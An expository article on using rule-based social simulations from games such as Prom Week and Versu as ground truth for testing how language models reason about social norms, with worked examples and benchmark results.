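# Hand-authored social rule systems as ground truth for testing how language models reason about norms

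## What counts as a correct answer about a social norm

Social norms are a group's informal rules about what its members may do, what they must do, and what others will disapprove of. Large language models now advise people on these rules and act among people who hold them, so researchers test how well the models reason about norms. Such a test needs an answer key, which is harder to get for manners than for arithmetic. Researchers can take one from simulations, many of them made for games and interactive stories, whose designers wrote the social rules in a form that a computer can run.

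Ruth is hosting a dinner for six and pours a red wine. Daniel tastes it and says, loudly enough for the whole table to hear, that it reminds him of cough syrup. Nobody answers. Ines, who has never been to the house before, looks at her plate. Was Daniel rude?

Most readers will say yes, and most could also name a fact that would change their minds. Daniel might have brought the bottle himself, Ruth might have just asked for frank opinions, or the two might have been insulting each other's wine for twenty years. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, argue that norms govern how people treat strangers, while among family and friends what is appropriate depends on their history together (their example is friends who take turns paying for dinner). Before marking "yes" as correct, an examiner has to settle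 that history and then decide whose judgment counts if Ruth took offence and Daniel's friends think she should not have.

### Norms, preferences, habits and walls

For these tests, a norm is a shared expectation about what people may or must do, which others uphold by reacting when someone breaks it. A sanction is a visible negative reaction to such a breach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists correction, disapproving body language, open criticism, gossip, ostracism and even violence. The silence at Ruth's table is probably a sanction too, though people also go quiet when they are eating.

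Some definitions of a social norm don't require sanctions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) cites anthropological evidence that some norms carry none, and notes that people often follow a norm even when they are anonymous and nobody could catch them. It gives more weight to expectations, following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. In Bicchieri's account, people prefer to follow a norm provided they believe both that enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it, perhaps with a penalty if they don't. Test designers tend to prefer definitions that include sanctions because a sanction gives them something to observe.

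Bicchieri's two conditions help to separate norms from preferences and habits. Daniel's dislike of sweet wine is a preference, because he would dislike it whatever the rest of the table thought. A habit can be common to a whole population without being a norm. The encyclopedia's example is brushing one's teeth in the morning, which people do whether or not they expect others to do it. Anyone who only counted behaviour would be unable to tell tooth-brushing from a rule of fairness. They could also miss a norm that shapes conduct while nobody visibly obeys it. The same entry recounts a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid having to share their catch.

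A person can break a norm but not a physical constraint. Daniel cannot pour from an empty bottle, but he can insult someone even if a norm forbids it. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) preserves this difference by leaving every forbidden move possible and penalising it afterwards. Many games instead remove illegal moves from the menu, so players never have to learn the norm.

### Three places to get an answer

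The obvious way to find out whether a remark was rude is to ask people. For *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. In the study, 555 people in the United States rated how appropriate the scenarios were on a scale from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each scenario. The average rating served as the correct answer. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, came closer to those averages than any participant did. Three models from later that year came closer than at least 96% of participants.

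The result is impressive, but the comparison is a little lopsided because the researchers asked the models to estimate the group's average and asked each person only for their own rating. They argue that a rating of appropriateness is already a person's estimate of the common standard. A more serious problem is that the answer key consists of averages, and an average of 4.5 can mean that everyone finds a behaviour middling, or that half the country finds it fine and the other half finds it disgraceful. Economists have a partial remedy for the gap between private opinion and shared standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms, Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber gave raters an incentive to match the most common answer, and so to report what the group thinks. With either method, anyone who has the ratings can check a model's answer against them, but the answer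 key depends on who gave the ratings.

The second source is a simulation whose author has written rules in advance for what gives offence. The rules apply to the social state, which is the full set of recorded facts about the characters at one moment: traits, feelings, relationships and past events. Johnson-Bey, Nelson and Mateas survey a dozen such systems in *Exploring the Design Space of Social Physics Engines in Games* and find that they use different combinations of these facts. For Ruth's dinner, the state might record that Ruth is the host, that she chose the wine, that she and Daniel are old friends, and that Daniel criticised the wine at 8.40 in front of four other people. Suppose one rule says that a guest who criticises the host's food or drink in front of others offends the host unless the host asked for an opinion. A program can then compute whether Daniel gave offence, and it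 will get the same answer every time it runs.

A rule in plain English is not enough to fix the correct answer. For *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (2024), He, Ranathunga and colleagues wrote ten household norms as ordinary sentences, then needed three people per story to vote on whether anyone had broken them. An executable rule makes the vote unnecessary, and its answer is ground truth in the strict sense that it is fixed independently of the model under test. But "correct" then means only "follows from what the rule's author wrote". Johnson-Bey and colleagues acknowledge that engines of this type are designed to produce behaviour that players will believe, rather than realistic behaviour. One game they describe has a shared store of cultural knowledge in which skateboards are cool and homework is lame.

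Many of these systems come from interactive drama, in which simulated characters respond to what the player does as a story unfolds. In *Façade* (Mateas and Stern, 2005), a one-act play for a single player, the player is an old friend visiting a couple, Grace and Trip, on an evening that may end their marriage. In newer work such as *Towards Enhanced Immersion and Agency for LLM-based Interactive Drama* (2025), language models play the characters, guided by a script. This allows freer conversation but removes the ground truth, because a character's reaction to an insult now comes from the same kind of system a tester would want to examine.

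Most real norms grew out of people dealing with one another, without anyone writing them, and a simulation can imitate that process. In an agent-based model, individual agents follow formal rules and the researcher watches what happens at the level of the community (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science*, 2023). The agents may be a few lines of code each, or they may be LLM agents, which are large language models that repeatedly observe, choose an action and see its result. If six such agents dine together for a hundred simulated evenings and end up always praising the wine, that regularity has emerged from their interactions without anyone writing it in.

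A researcher can measure afterwards whether the agents converged, but has no answer key beforehand, and a second run may converge on something else. Convergence also does not solve the tooth-brushing problem. Before calling the praise a norm, a researcher would want to see what happens to an agent who withholds it.

### Five tasks at one table

"Understanding norms" covers at least five abilities, and a model can have some of them without the others.

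The most basic skill is remembering the social state. Suppose Ruth told Ines before dinner that she had made the wine herself, while Daniel was out parking the car, and a model is asked who at the table knows whose wine it is. The question doesn't involve a norm, but a model that has lost track of the fact will misjudge everything that depends on it. This is harder over a long evening because facts can stop being true. For example, an apology at 9:00 may cancel an offence at 8:40.

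Applying a stated norm means taking a rule as given and deciding whether a particular act breaks it. If the rule forbids criticising the host's wine unless asked, Daniel broke it if Ruth hadn't asked anyone for an opinion, but not if she had. Tests can use exceptions like this to check whether a model is applying the rule or relying on a general sense that insults are bad.

Ines has the harder job of inferring a norm that no one has stated. She saw the table go quiet after the cough-syrup remark, but she can't tell from the silence whether the problem was the wine, the volume, the mention of medicine at dinner, or Daniel drinking before the toast. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) points out that most real sanctions are similarly uninformative, since people fall silent, keep away or leave someone out without saying which rule that person broke. In the paper's experiment,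 a newcomer joined a group of language models that discussed exam questions under a hidden, deliberately silly norm, such as saying "brimble" instead of "because". If the newcomer broke the norm, the others answered only "No response." Newcomers with only a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the norm. Newcomers with an added component for inferring norms did better, but when the group also had harmless quirks of speech, these newcomers copied those too.

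The same researchers note that stating the norm outright would have reduced the exercise to following instructions. *NormGym* shows how much this matters. GPT-5.6 Sol finished its task without a violation in 90.7% of episodes when it knew the norm and in 44.0% when it had to discover it. A headline score should therefore not combine tests that state the rules in the prompt with tests that hide them.

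Predicting what a character will do is a different task again. Daniel is proud, he is on his third glass, and he has never apologised to Ruth before, so he will most likely make a second joke instead of apologising.

The last task is to act within the norm. Ruth asks Ines what she thinks of the wine. If a model is playing Ines, its reply has to be kind, preferably true, and keep the conversation going. Dozens of replies would do, so the answer key cannot be a single sentence. A rule system can still check the reply if something first translates free text into a move the rules recognise. *Façade* did this with hand-written patterns that reduced whatever the player typed to about thirty moves, such as praising Grace or agreeing with Trip. Any error in that translation becomes an error in the mark and is wrongly attributed to the model under test.

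### What Daniel will do and what he ought to do

The distinction between prediction and permission is the easiest of these to overlook when the answer key comes from a game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on normative cognition, a norm that someone has adopted serves both as a guide to conduct and as a standard for judging it. When a person follows the norm, what they will do matches what they ought to do. Daniel is misbehaving tonight, so it can be true both that he will make a second joke and that he ought not to.

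Treanor, Samuel and Nelson (2025), in *Slice of Life*, describe a game whose rules mix what people tend to do with what they ought to do. Its characters choose actions by volition, a score the program calculates by adding the weights of all the rules that apply. The designers say that these rules represent the characters' "social norms". One rule subtracts 3 from a character's inclination to be rude to a family member, which does sound like a norm. Another adds 2 to the inclination of an employee on a break to be rude to a customer who comes over to talk. Few people would read that as permission. It describes how tired employees tend to behave, which is useful in a game. But if a tester gave the scene to a language model, asked whether the employee *should* be rude, and marked the answer against the volition score, the test would penalise the model for favouring good manners. Such an engine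 can only establish what its characters are inclined to do. For judgments about what they ought to do, someone has to write a further rule that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden.

Related tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, provide evidence that models handle prediction and judgement separately. *SimpleToM* (2024) tests models with short stories, each followed by questions about what a character is aware of, what the character will do next, and whether the character's action was reasonable, in that order. In a dinner version, Daniel might have a spoiled bottle that he has not yet tasted. The questions would be whether he knows it is spoiled, whether he will drink from it, and, if he does, whether that was sensible.

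Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ran these questions on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. It answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly, but only 28.9% of the prediction questions and 26.2% of the judgement questions. Each question has two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%, and the model was making systematic errors on predictions and judgements. Its overall score of 51.5% is close to chance and hides these differences. When the prompt included a solved example from the same family of stories, prediction accuracy rose to 66.0% but judgement accuracy fell to 14.0%.

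Asking whether an action is reasonable given what someone knows differs slightly from asking whether a norm allows it, and stronger models may show a smaller gap between predicting behavior and judging it. DeepSeek-R1, the best judge in the original *SimpleToM* tests, scored 65.8% on whether the action was reasonable, still well below its results on the other two questions. Tests of norms should therefore ask separately whether someone will do something and whether they are allowed to, and report a score for each.

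### The question and the cases

Seven cases bear on how far a simulation with hand-written social rules can serve as an answer key for language models, and on what a good score in such an invented world would show about norms among real people. Three come from games and interactive drama: Comme il Faut, the engine behind the high-school game *Prom Week*; Versu, which keeps a record of offence at a dinner party much like Ruth's; and *Slice of Life*. The household stories of He and colleagues and the hidden rules of *NormGym* were designed to test language models. The last two are simulations of opinion and negotiation in which a program can compute the right answer, and societies of LLM agents, where norms emerge and there is no answer key in advance.

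## Comme il Faut and Prom Week: weighted rules for friendship and status

Comme il Faut (French for "as is proper") is a program that computes what simulated characters would like to do to one another and how they will respond. *Social Story Worlds With Comme il Faut* (McCoy, Treanor and colleagues, 2014) describes it as a game component that outputs the characters' inclinations, which each game turns into scenes in its own way. The largest game to use it is *Prom Week*, which a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz released in February 2012. The player steers 18 high-school students through the week before their senior dance.

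The designers separated actions, such as flirting or giving advice, from the rules about who is inclined to do them to whom. An author can therefore add one rule about friends and change how characters approach many actions, without rewriting any of them.

### What the engine records

Most of the social state consists of yes-or-no facts. Traits such as "brave" are permanent. Statuses such as "depressed" are temporary, and some are directed at a particular person, such as being angry at a classmate. Relationships apply equally to both people, and a pair can have more than one, such as housemates who are also rivals.

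The engine also keeps numerical scores, which the designers call networks, for how one character feels about another. Two characters can have different scores for each other. In one of the designers' examples, a woman's respect for her rival is 30 and the rival's respect for her is 85. *Prom Week* has 44 traits, 34 statuses, three relationships (friends, dating and enemies) and three networks (buddy, romance and cool).

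A cultural knowledge base lists things in the characters' world and records who likes, dislikes, wants or owns them. It can also give each thing one adjective that everyone accepts. In McCoy and colleagues' example from the comic strip Garfield, everyone agrees that Mondays are boring, but Garfield's owner Jon may still love them. The engine stores both facts separately, whereas an average of people's ratings would blend them.

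The social facts database records past events. Each entry has a time, a sentence template for retelling the event, and labels chosen by the author, such as "mean" or "embarrassing". Authors can add events from before the game starts by giving them negative times. Rules can refer to these events, for example by lowering a character's willingness to befriend someone who has recently been cruel to them.

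Every character learns of every event immediately, so questions about who knows what won't work as tests. The answer to the one about which of Ruth's guests knows who made the wine would always be "everyone". *Mismanor*, a later research prototype set in a country manor, partly fixed this by adding pieces of knowledge with statuses such as "known by Violet".

### Preconditions and weights

Characters act on one another through social exchanges. In each exchange, an initiator tries to change something between themselves and a responder, who accepts or rejects the attempt. The change the initiator wants is called the intent. Several exchanges can have the same intent, so a student who wants to start dating someone might try a pick-up line or simply ask.

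A precondition determines whether an exchange is possible, while an influence rule makes it more or less likely. Whenever an influence rule's condition holds, the program adds the rule's weight to the character's volition. The designers' example is a pair of generals on opposite sides of a Napoleonic war. If a precondition blocks alliances between opposing sides, the two can never become allies. With a large negative weight instead, they will usually stay apart, but enough mutual respect could outweigh it.

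McCoy and colleagues think authors can convey a world's norms through their choice between the two devices. Characters can break a norm only if it is written as a weight.

Samuel (2016), in *Crafting Stories Through Play*, gives three of *Prom Week*'s influence rules with their weights. Ben Samuel was the game's lead engineer.

- If someone is cheating on you, your inclination to stop dating them rises by 15.
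- If you are angry with a friend, your inclination to do friendly things with them falls by 5.
- If your crush has recently done something romantic towards you, your inclination to become friends with them falls by 10, because you now hope for more.

A rule's condition can be much more elaborate. It can set a threshold, such as having at least four friends to be popular. It can also depend on the order of events. In one *Prom Week* rule, if someone is mean to you and a third person is then mean to them, you become more inclined to befriend the third person. The rule does not apply if the same two events happen in the opposite order. A language model could remember both events and still misapply the rule.

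With thousands of rules, authors lose track of which ones overlap or contradict each other, so the designers grouped rules into microtheories, each of which applies only when a particular fact holds. In a police comedy, the microtheory for "partner" would define what partnership means in that world: partners come when called for backup, and each wants revenge on anyone who injures the other.

Microtheories affect every exchange with a given intent, and individual exchanges can add exceptions. For example, someone who feels superior to a classmate is generally less inclined to befriend them but may be more inclined to give them advice, which could lead to friendship anyway.

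### Simon asks Naomi out

McCoy and colleagues follow one decision in *Prom Week* from start to finish. Simon has a crush on his popular friend Naomi, who feels little romance towards him. They both like scientific calculators, which the whole school considers lame. Naomi once asked Simon for help with homework and he mistook it for a romantic advance, an event the database records as embarrassing.

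The cycle begins with volition formation, in which the program checks which rules apply to each pair of characters, adds up their weights and ranks the possible exchanges. Simon's crush makes him more inclined to ask Naomi out, and the embarrassing incident makes him less inclined, but his trait "oblivious" counteracts that effect. "Ask out" ranks first on his list.

The player then chooses an exchange, and the program calculates a second score for the responder. The paper gives the direction of most of these influences but not their sizes, so all the weights in this table are invented.

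| Score | Rule that applies | Invented weight |
|---|---|---|
| Simon asks Naomi out | He has a crush on her | +12 |
| | He has embarrassed himself | −6 |
| | He is oblivious | +5 |
| | **Total** | **+11** |
| Naomi accepts | They are friends | +4 |
| | She feels little romance towards him | −3 |
| | He is not popular | −6 |
| | He is unpopular and recently did something embarrassing | −4 |
| | **Total** | **−9** |

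If Simon's next-best option, talking to Naomi about calculators, scores 7, then asking her out ranks first with 11. Naomi's score is negative, so she turns him down.

The table also shows what would have happened in other circumstances. Without the homework incident, Naomi's score would be −5 and she would still refuse. If Simon were popular, neither of the last two rules would apply, so her score would be +1 and she would accept. On these weights, Naomi refuses because Simon is unpopular, although a reader of the story might well blame the homework.

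Saved games contain real scores of this kind. *Generating Natural Language Retellings from Prom Week Play Traces* (Antoun et al.) reproduces one in which a student, Doug, tries to make plans with Cassandra. Her score is −3, so she refuses. He then confides in Chloe, whose score is 19, and she listens. Doug's score for making plans with Cassandra is −1, so the rules weighed slightly against the idea, but the player had him do it anyway.

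Once the program has determined the response, it selects a scene that shows it. *Prom Week* has 43 versions of the "Ask Out" scene, each with its own preconditions. Among the versions that fit, the program generally picks the one with the most specific conditions. Simon and Naomi are friends, so in the scene it picks, she turns him down kindly.

The scene also changes the social state, but only for the characters who take part directly. It can raise or lower their network scores, start or end a relationship, and add or remove statuses. Cassandra's refusal, for instance, leaves Doug lonely. Trigger rules then apply to the whole cast and change the state whenever their conditions hold, whichever scene led to it. After that, the program recalculates everyone's volitions and the next turn begins.

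### A rule that needs a third person

Some social facts about two people depend on a third. McCoy and colleagues give the example of cheating, in which a character who has a partner is also dating someone else. They note that the rules of *The Sims 3*, a commercial game about simulated households, could not express this because they could refer only to the two characters in an interaction.

If Ana is dating Ben and Ben starts dating Caro as well, then by the definition Ben is cheating on Ana, and the published rule adds 15 to Ana's inclination to end the relationship. A language model that considered only what Ana and Ben had said and done to each other would miss this change, because it comes from Ben's relationship with Caro.

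The definition also makes Ben guilty of cheating on Caro, which is easy to overlook if the story presents Caro as the intruder. It has no exception for couples who have agreed to see other people. The designers discuss a similar trigger rule, which labels anyone with two partners a "two-timer", as a way to enforce monogamy in worlds where that is the norm.

Comme il Faut is awkward to use when a situation involves more people. Samuel and colleagues later built a successor, the Ensemble Engine, in which a rule can name any number of characters and authors can define their own categories of social fact. In Samuel's example, two couples have swapped partners. A single Ensemble rule can detect this, while Comme il Faut would need several rules and temporary statuses to pass information between them.

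Ensemble also improved how the victim of a rumour is chosen. In *Prom Week*, the player chose who would spread a rumour and who would hear it, and the program picked a victim who met the preconditions. Ensemble can weigh the candidates and pick, for example, a friend who has just made a pass at the date of the character spreading the rumour.

Ensemble also includes an authoring tool that shows the social state at each step and highlights what has changed, which would help anyone compiling an answer key. In *Social Play in Non-Player Character Dialog*, Treanor, McCoy and Sullivan (2015) extended Comme il Faut with social practices, which divide an interaction into smaller steps that the player can influence. *Slice of Life* later used such practices with Ensemble.

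### Five thousand rules from films and television

*Prom Week*'s designers wrote more than 5,000 influence rules, which they also call social considerations. The Expressive Intelligence Studio, the group behind the game, gives a simple example and a complicated one in its blog post *Prom Week*. The simple rule makes characters more likely to be nice to their friends. Under the complicated rule, if a friend has been spending a lot of time with someone you are not friends with, and not much with you, you become jealous and more likely to be clingy.

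The team took these rules from films and series rather than from observing teenagers. According to UC Santa Cruz's *'Prom Week' breaks new ground in computer game design* (2012), they watched titles such as *Mean Girls* and *Sex and the City* and wrote down recurring patterns of social behaviour. Noah Wardrip-Fruin, one of the project's two faculty advisers, compared this to "ethnographic note-taking, but with media".

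Samuel reports that the team then cut some of the rules they had found to make the game more enjoyable. They kept some of the genre's stereotypes so that players would quickly understand the school, but left out or reversed others, including many about gender and sexuality. A model that had learned from many high-school films might do well where the game keeps the stereotypes and badly where it omits or reverses them, for reasons unrelated to its ability to follow rules.

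The designers call this style of play "social physics", by analogy with physics puzzle games such as *Angry Birds*, in which players find solutions that those games' designers never planned. In *Prom Week*, a player who wants to end a feud between a student called Zack and a bully can turn the two into friends or ruin the bully's social standing.

The comparison with physics engines works less well for the rules themselves. Johnson-Bey and colleagues point out that ordinary physics engines share an agreed set of equations, while no such set exists for human relationships. Nothing outside the game establishes that being cheated on should count for 15 points and being angry with a friend for 5. If an author changed the 15 to a 4, some of the answers in a test would change, and no measurement could show which version was correct. This is a problem for anyone using the rules as a test, though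 it wasn't for the team, which was not trying to recreate everyday social life.

### What the players' records show

The published evaluation of *Prom Week* relies on reviews and records of play. Between the game's release and 17 May 2012, its server collected 13,003 records, of which 5,425 came from the main stories and the rest from tutorials and free play.

McCoy and colleagues looked most closely at 263 complete playthroughs of Simon's story, and no two were the same. Players had at least 100 possible opening moves and used only 11 of them, but by the fourth turn nearly every path was unique.

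Simon's story has five optional goals, such as making five friends or starting to date someone. The 263 players completed 610 goals, an average of 2.32 each, or about 46% of the 1,315 possible. Only one playthrough showed no progress towards any goal.

The variety of paths shows little beyond the size of the game, since someone clicking at random would also produce a unique path after a few turns. The narrow range of opening moves is more informative. It suggests that players were trying to achieve something, although the game also gave them hints about whom to befriend. The goal figures suggest that many players learned to use the rules, but it is hard to say how well, because the paper does not report how many goals random play would achieve.

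None of these numbers measures whether the rules agree with people's norms. A player can work out that popular students reject unpopular ones, and use this to win, without thinking that real students behave that way or that they should. To measure agreement, researchers would have had to show people the scenes and ask whether they expected Naomi's refusal, or whether Simon was wrong to ask. McCoy and colleagues state that their evaluation covers only reception and play records, and they leave a more rigorous one for later.

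The closest thing to evidence on agreement is Samuel's account of early versions, which is not very encouraging. Players often asked why a character had wanted to do something or had responded in a certain way. Samuel suggests that behaviour can look random when the program weighs too many factors at once, or when players and authors come from different cultures.

In response, the team displayed more of the characters' reasons and let players spend points to see them in advance. Some of the reasons were still puzzling. For example, Chloe wanted to give Doug advice partly because her friends did not generally think he was uncool. The confusion shows that players did not always recognise the rules as their own. The rules may still have described people accurately, since even a realistic rule can be hard to see from outside.

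### Exact answers and missing verdicts

A tester can still get exact answers to many questions from an engine like this. The tester can look up a status to see who is angry at whom, or count database entries to find how often Simon has embarrassed himself in the last ten turns. The program can also list the rules that applied to Naomi's decision, show which action ranked first for Simon, and recalculate both after the tester changes a single fact.

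Material for such questions already exists in the 67,952 play records that the *Prom Week* server held by 2016. These records contain what the program needs to reconstruct the social state that the player created.

Questions about wording are less suitable, because Antoun and colleagues found that the dialogue templates include randomly selected elements. Questions about what a character will do next also need care, because the engine ranks Simon's options but the player normally chooses among the top five, and can use points to go further down the list. If an inclination is strong enough, the character acts on it without the player after a few turns' warning. A test that asked what Simon will do would first have to replace the player with a fixed rule, such as always taking the highest-scoring option.

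The engine does not compute a comparable answer to whether a character behaved badly. Naomi's total adds a preference (she feels little romance) to a consideration of status (Simon is unpopular) without distinguishing between them. Her −9 means only that she is unwilling to date him, not that dating him would break a rule or that he did anything wrong by asking.

As with the rude employee in *Slice of Life*, a high score here does not imply approval of the action. In Samuel's example, jealousy might incline a character to spread rumours about the partner of someone they have a crush on.

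The responder's decision does not supply the judgement either. In an example from EIS's *Prom Week's "Social Exchanges"*, Cassandra tries to spread rumours about her enemy Naomi, but Simon doesn't believe her because he is better friends with Naomi. If he had been closer to Cassandra, he might have believed the rumours, but spreading them would have been just as unkind.

Players supplied the moral judgements themselves. One reviewer quoted by Samuel manipulated the characters in ways the rules allowed, but stopped playing because he disliked the person he felt like when he did it.

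Two parts of the engine come closer to a verdict. One is the set of labels on past events, which in *Prom Week* include "mean", "rude" and "taboo". A tester can determine exactly whether the database records an act as rude. But the author assigned that label to a particular scene by hand, so the program does not work out rudeness from the circumstances, which a guest at Ruth's table would have to do.

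The other is the trigger rule, since "anyone dating two people is a two-timer" classifies conduct. If further rules made other students avoid two-timers, the game would contain an expectation and a reaction to breaking it, which is most of what a norm requires. The tester would still have to add a rule that counts two-timing as forbidden, and decide whether that rule should apply to a couple who had agreed to date other people.

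## Versu: recording offence at a dinner party

Versu is a platform for interactive drama that stores a broken norm as a fact. A tester would have to add this step to *Prom Week*. *Versu* (Evans and Short, 2014) describes a text game in which simulated characters make their own decisions and the player controls one of them. Richard Evans, who had led the AI programming on *The Sims 3*, and Emily Short, a writer of interactive fiction, developed Versu at Linden Lab, the company behind the virtual world *Second Life*.

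The first stories, released for the iPad in February 2013, are set in the England of Jane Austen's novels. In *A Family Supper*, the player joins a dinner at the Quinns' house, where the guests include a rakish poet called Brown and a naive young woman called Lucy. The player can press "more" to watch the others eat and talk, or "act" to open a menu of actions, some of them rude.

### The shy host and other predecessors

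Evans and Short made several early design decisions in response to problems in *Façade*, the play about Grace and Trip's marriage. *Façade* often matched what players typed to the wrong move. Versu avoids this error by having players choose actions from a menu. *Façade* also ties behaviour to particular characters. It has instructions for Trip making cocktails, but none for making cocktails in general. In Versu, writers define behaviour for roles such as host and guest, which any character can fill. A tester could therefore direct the same insult at a different guest and see what changes.

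*Façade*'s couple can take offence, for instance if the player kisses one of them. But in *Implementing Injunctive Social Norms Using Defeasible Reasoning*, Blass and Horswill (2015) say they know of no general representation of norms behind these reactions. *The Sims 3* came closer. Its rule engine removed inappropriate actions from a character's options and recognised when someone performed one. This let the designers create characters with the trait "inappropriate", who misbehaved on purpose.

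While working on a prototype of that game, Evans noticed that a shy character had invited guests and then left them standing outside. *A Family Supper* (Reed, 2021), a history that shares the game's title, quotes Evans's explanation that the character had an urge to follow the norm of letting guests in, but his shyness outweighed it. Evans changed the weights so that the character opened the door, but this was still unsatisfying because he should have opened it *reluctantly*. Versu is a text game in large part because text can show reluctance with one adverb, while an animated game would need a new animation for every reluctant action.

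In 2010 Evans demonstrated an unpublished prototype in the style of *The Sims*. It used a deontic logic, which is a formal language for stating what ought to be the case. According to Blass and Horswill, the prototype's norms were explicit rules that could change during play. In *Introducing Exclusion Logic as a Deontic Logic*, Evans sets out such a language and mentions a simulation of turn-taking, social status, queuing and taboo that ran on it. This simulation was probably the same prototype.

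In this logic, an obligation can go unfulfilled, but two incompatible things cannot both be obligatory. Evans tries it on a well-known puzzle. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them. He doesn't go. These four statements are hard to keep both consistent and independent of one another in standard deontic logic. In Evans's version, it follows that Jones, who has failed in one duty, ought not to say he is coming. The puzzle would make a good question for a language model, since people often have to work out what they owe others after doing something wrong.

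### A world made of sentences

Versu uses the same logic, called exclusion logic, to store its entire social state as a set of sentences. Authors write them in a programming language called Praxis. Evans and Short give these examples:

- `brown.class!upper` means that Brown is upper class.
- `brown.in!dining_room` means that Brown is in the dining room.
- `process.dinner.dining_room.participant.brown` means that Brown is one of the people having dinner there.

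A dot allows other values alongside the one given, while an exclamation mark excludes them. Adding Lucy as a participant leaves Brown at the table. Adding `brown.in!study` automatically deletes the sentence that puts him in the dining room. In many older planning languages, the author has to write that deletion by hand, and if they forget, Brown is in two rooms at once. If an answer key contained leftover facts like this, correct answers would be marked wrong.

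An author can also delete all the sentences that begin the same way at once. Removing `process.dinner.dining_room` removes the list of diners and anything else stored under that dinner. This makes it easy to clear up after an event, but it also means the author has to decide how long the program should keep each fact.

### Actions that exist only within a practice

Versu organises behaviour into social practices, which are recurring situations written as structures that offer actions to their participants. Several practices can run at once. During the Quinns' supper, one practice offers food and drink while another offers replies to whatever Brown has just said. A character can choose from the actions offered by every practice they are in.

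The *regulative* view treats a practice as a restriction on actions that people could perform anyway. For example, people can physically drive on either side of the road, and a rule to drive on the left removes one option to prevent collisions. On the *constitutive* view, some actions exist only because of the practice. For example, pushing a piece of ivory across a board counts as moving a pawn only in a game of chess.

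Evans (2013), in *Computer Models of Social Practices*, borrows the formula "x counts as y in context c" from the philosopher John Searle. For example, raising a hand counts as voting when a meeting is taking a vote. Daniel's remark at Ruth's table that the wine reminds him of cough syrup counts as insulting his host's wine, though the same words would count as a tasting note at a blind tasting.

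Versu applies the constitutive view literally. Every action belongs to a practice, and nobody can perform it unless that practice is running. The player chose "insult the wine" from a menu, so the program never has to interpret Daniel's remark. A language model that reads only the dialogue has to work out that the remark is an insult, and a tester who includes the action's name in the prompt gives away that part of the answer.

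The constitutive view explains which actions exist, but not which are wrong. A dinner guest can either praise the wine or insult it, so the author has to add the norm against insulting it separately.

### From a broken norm to a reaction

Evans and Short wanted computer-controlled characters to understand norms and usually respect them. They also wanted the player to be free to break norms, and the other characters to notice when that happened. Versu does this in four steps.

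1. The author adds a mark to the effects of an action that breaks a norm. If the practice requires an action, performing it can leave a mark showing that the character respected the requirement.
2. When a computer-controlled character is deciding what to do, the program actually carries out each available action, scores the resulting world against the character's desires, and undoes the action. Most characters have a strong desire to respect norms, so an action that leaves a violation mark gets a much lower score.
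3. The player sees the same actions in a menu and can choose any of them.
4. If someone breaks a norm, the practice that keeps track of it opens a smaller practice for the others. This offers them responses such as disapproving, forgiving, getting angry or, in extreme cases, throwing the person out.

The responses are actions too, so other characters can judge them. In a game that Reed describes, the player makes Elizabeth Bennet drink too much and belch. Mr Quinn tells her to pull herself together, and Mrs Quinn then tells him that he is being excessive. A test could include one question about whether Elizabeth broke a norm and another about whether each of the Quinns thinks Mr Quinn's rebuke was fair.

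Even praise can lower others' opinion of a guest. In *Versu: Conversation Implementation*, Short and Evans describe a guest, Miss Bates, who makes a sycophantic remark about the wine. Brown can take it as politeness or as a sign of low breeding, or he can ignore it. If he decides it shows low breeding, the others can consider him discerning or a snob.

In conversation, too, whether an act is marked as a violation can depend on the circumstances. For each conversation, the program records who should speak next, if anyone, and which topics are current. If Ruth asks Ines what she thinks of the wine, Ines should speak next. Daniel would be interrupting if he answered for her, and Ines would commit a minor violation if she stayed silent. If Ruth asks the whole table, neither is a violation. The program works this out from the state of the conversation, whereas in *Prom Week* a writer had to label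 a scene "rude" by hand.

### Daniel insults the wine

Evans and Short list insulting the wine as an example of a violation but don't print the code for it. The sentences below are an invented version in their notation, with Ruth's guests in place of the Quinns'.

| What happens | What the program adds |
|---|---|
| The guests are eating and Ruth is happy | `process.dinner.dining_room.participant.daniel` |
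| | `ruth.emotion!pleased` |
| Daniel insults the wine | `process.dinner.dining_room.violation.daniel.insulted_wine` |
| The others get a chance to react | `process.react.daniel.insulted_wine` |
| Ruth disapproves | `ruth.emotion!annoyed` |
| | `ruth.relationship.daniel.role.guest!bad!insulted_wine` |
| Ines thinks Ruth was too harsh | `ines.relationship.ruth.role.host!bad!scolded_daniel` |

The second entry, the violation mark, records that Daniel broke a norm of the dinner. The third, the reaction practice, only gives the others ways to respond. The mark would remain even if they all ignored the remark.

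Ruth's annoyance replaces her pleasure because a Versu character has only one emotion at a time. Versu records her opinion of Daniel as a guest in a separate sentence, which includes her reason. Versu's characters judge each other by role, so Ruth could think Daniel is a bad guest and still consider him a loyal friend.

These facts also last for different lengths of time. The reaction practice deletes itself as soon as something newer happens, so that nobody responds to earlier events. Ruth's annoyance disappears when she next feels something else, but her opinion of Daniel can outlast it. This version stores the violation mark under the dinner, so the mark disappears if the author deletes the dinner when the guests go home. A tester who later asked whether Daniel had been rude would find no record of it. The author also has to decide whether Ruth's forgiveness should remove the mark or only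 improve her opinion of him.

The exception for a host who asks for opinions is easy to add. Praxis allows conditional effects, so the author could have the insult record offence only if Ruth had not asked.

### Why a mark is more useful than a weight

Characters in Versu still choose actions by adding up numbers, much as characters in Comme il Faut do. Brown enjoys annoying upper-class men, so an action's score rises by 20 for each one it annoys. Suppose his desire to respect norms subtracts 50 (an invented figure) from the score of any action that leaves a violation mark, and saying nothing scores 0.

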